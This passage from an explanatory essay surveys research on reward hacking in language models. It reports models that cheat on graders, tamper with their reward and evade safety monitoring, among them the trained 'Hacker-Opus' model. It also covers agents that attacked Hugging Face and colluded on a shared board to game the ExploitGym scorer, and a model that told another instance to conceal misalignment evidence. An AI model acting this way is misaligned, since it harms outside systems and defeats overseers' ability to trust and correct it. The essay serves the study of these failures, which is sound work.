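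If the checks are flawed, any comparison between a base model and its trained version can be ambiguous in the same way, because training could raise the success rate by teaching the model to pass the check instead of doing the task. METR adds that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

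In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on programming tasks could make a model misbehave more widely. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat, then ran reinforcement learning in production coding environments where cheating worked. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which reviews this research, describes the resulting misalignment as strong and consistent. MacDiarmid and colleagues could largely prevent the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, although the model still cheated. This fits the simulator view quite well. If the instructions permit cheating, a character who cheats isn't defying anyone, so rewarding the cheating needn't strengthen defiance.

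In a later, larger-scale Anthropic experiment, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They consider this a plausible proxy for a training run whose developers had made no serious effort to prevent cheating. The model, which they call Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat and then went much further in simulated tests. It attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. In these cases, its chain of thought emphasised satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

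But Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaving wouldn't have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or efforts to gain reward beyond the current episode (one attempt at a task). They conclude that the model seeks reward within the episode.

This makes Hacker-Opus a serious candidate for the reward optimizer that Turner thought unlikely, but its willingness to tamper with reward doesn't establish that it would reliably choose reward over the task. The result is also consistent with his account of the mechanism. In 80 hackable environments, attention to the grader often led to reward, so training would have reinforced that attention.

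The checkpoint from which the training started never carried out an unauthorised attack in the same simulations, which is good evidence that the training caused the attacks. But the trained version had more reinforcement learning as well as more experience of cheating, so this comparison alone can't show that cheating was responsible. Researchers could separate the two effects by training a third version for equally long on environments repaired to prevent cheating.

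In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model learned cheats that depended on the context and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments. It didn't become broadly misaligned, and it generalised little beyond seeking success or reward when either was fairly easy to get. By contrast, Betley and colleagues (2025) produced broad misalignment through supervised training on insecure code, with no reward.

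The widest changes in behaviour came from studies that trained the model partly or wholly on insecure code or documents about cheating. Reward alone produced narrower changes, though in Hacker-Opus they were severe. This suggests that training on the texts helped widen the changes, but the studies also used different models, environments and amounts of training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging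 Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 took part in the attack.

According to noze, the investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept such cheats.

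An evaluation score doesn't normally change a model's weights, so the agents were probably not being reinforced for this behavior at the time. The tendency must have come from earlier training, the prompt, or the other agents' messages. An agent that reads another agent's plan on a shared board may just follow it, so the 700 participants shouldn't be counted as 700 independent decisions to attack.

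The agents' motive is inferred, and the investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. The inference is still plausible, because the agents spent days working on the scorer, which is hard to explain if they mainly wanted to solve the tasks.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The best evidence about the cause is indirect until someone traces the behaviour through OpenAI's training runs. Hacker-Opus attacked outside systems in a simulation based on this incident, and Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor.

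### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can learn more about a model's motives by changing what it believes the grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. In one OpenAI test, the prompt asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. A late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run reasoned that it should produce an even number and returned 4.

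Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, think such prompts are an unreliable measure, because a model may distrust what it finds in them. They instead fine-tune the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as though some fact were true. One copy learns that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use list comprehensions:

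$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}(\text{grader prefers them})-\text{rate}(\text{grader opposes them})$$

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points. Mentioning list comprehensions in the documents might make both copies use them more, but that effect would cancel out. A negative gap would mean the model followed the user instead.

The researchers applied this test to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, before any safety training. The grader gap generally grew from early checkpoints to late ones. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the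 task, and this belief affected whether the late checkpoint kept its promise much more than it affected the early checkpoint.

To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Nobody had deliberately trained the unmodified model to cheat, so its gap suggests that some sensitivity to graders is already common.

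This is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning itself can make a model more responsive to its scorer, because all the o3 checkpoints share the same pretraining. The researchers say it doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A weaker reading of the gap is that a late checkpoint might be writing the kind of program it predicts a model like itself would write, since documents about what graders reward also imply something about how trained models write.

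### Outcome rewards and stated reasoning

Much of the evidence about models' motives comes from their chains of thought, but a model rewarded only for its answer can write reasoning that didn't produce that answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how the connection between reasoning and answer changes during training.

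Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after k of its T tokens and makes the model answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability it then gives to the answer it reached with the full reasoning, and p_T the probability with nothing cut. The measure is

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Suppose the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second half. Each position in the first half contributes 0.37 (using natural logarithms) and each one in the second half contributes nothing, so CIR is about 0.18. If the probability were 0.9 from the start, CIR would be zero, and the reasoning would have made no difference to the answer.

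The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the text and ask another language model to infer it twice, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which that model's two answers agree. The test is lenient because reasoning that omits important steps can still point to the right answer.

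Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzles and other reasoning tasks improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a geometry task, the trained model wrote out concrete calculations that led to its answer. On a task about transforming matrices, its accuracy rose while its reasoning shrank to vague plans.

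The scores were probably low because the model didn't need to reason on many of these tasks. Yu and colleagues trained another copy to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering did about as well as reasoning, with an average accuracy 5 points higher. On the other tasks, the reasoning model was ahead by 18 points. The low scores therefore don't imply that reasoning contributes nothing on long mathematics problems or programming tasks, where a model usually needs intermediate steps to reach the answer.

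They found two remedies. The first is a small amount of supervised training, before reinforcement learning, on a stronger model's reasoning with the final answers left out. They tried this on eight tasks where both measures had been near zero. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. The larger sets of examples also raised final accuracy from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

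The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. This improved both measures without lowering accuracy, and needed no examples from a stronger model. It did not reliably help on tasks where the model's initial accuracy was close to zero. Rewarding SR could also lead a model to cheat by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers removed paraphrases of the question and measured again. The gains remained. CIR could have a similar weakness, because a model can raise it by becoming worse at answering without its reasoning.

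Neither remedy ensures that a chain of thought reveals a motive. A model could write out every calculation that led to its answer and still omit why it pursued the score. In synthetic word problems, a program can check and reward each arithmetic step, but there is no comparable check for motives.

### Explanations other than a goal

When a model exploits a scorer, we learn that its training and the prompt made the exploit likely in that situation. If the model pursues its score as a stable goal, it should also find new routes to a high score on unfamiliar tasks, and change its behavior when its beliefs about the scorer change. Hacker-Opus did the first in simulated attacks, and the late o3 checkpoints did the second. Most reports of cheating include no test for either behavior.

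Some cheating may be only a habit. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn to mark difficult tests as skipped without reasoning about reward. Such a habit would raise its score on similar programming tasks and have no effect elsewhere. The prompt can also cause cheating, since a model told to make the tests pass may treat that as the whole task. Rewording the instructions is an easy way to check for this.

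A model might also be pursuing a longer-term goal and hiding it. METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. METR could become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since those models may have learned to evade detection. When developers train against the cheating they detect, a model can avoid the penalty either by being honest or by concealing its cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol was not always open. OpenAI's incident reports include attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

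Imitation of pretraining text is harder to rule out. The web contains many descriptions of AI systems that cheat or chase reward, and a model may act the way those descriptions lead it to expect an AI to act. Imitation alone doesn't explain why the starting checkpoint of Hacker-Opus never carried out an unauthorised attack, or why the grader gap grew during o3's training. But a model could learn the pattern from the text and reward could then make it more common, which would be sharpening of motives instead of solutions.

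To test this, researchers could pretrain two small models on the same data, but remove all text about AI systems, reward and cheating from one model's corpus. They would then train both models with the same reinforcement learning in hackable environments. If both came to seek reward equally widely, reward would be enough to produce the pattern. If only the model with the full corpus did, developers could reduce reward-seeking by changing the pretraining text as well as by fixing their scorers.
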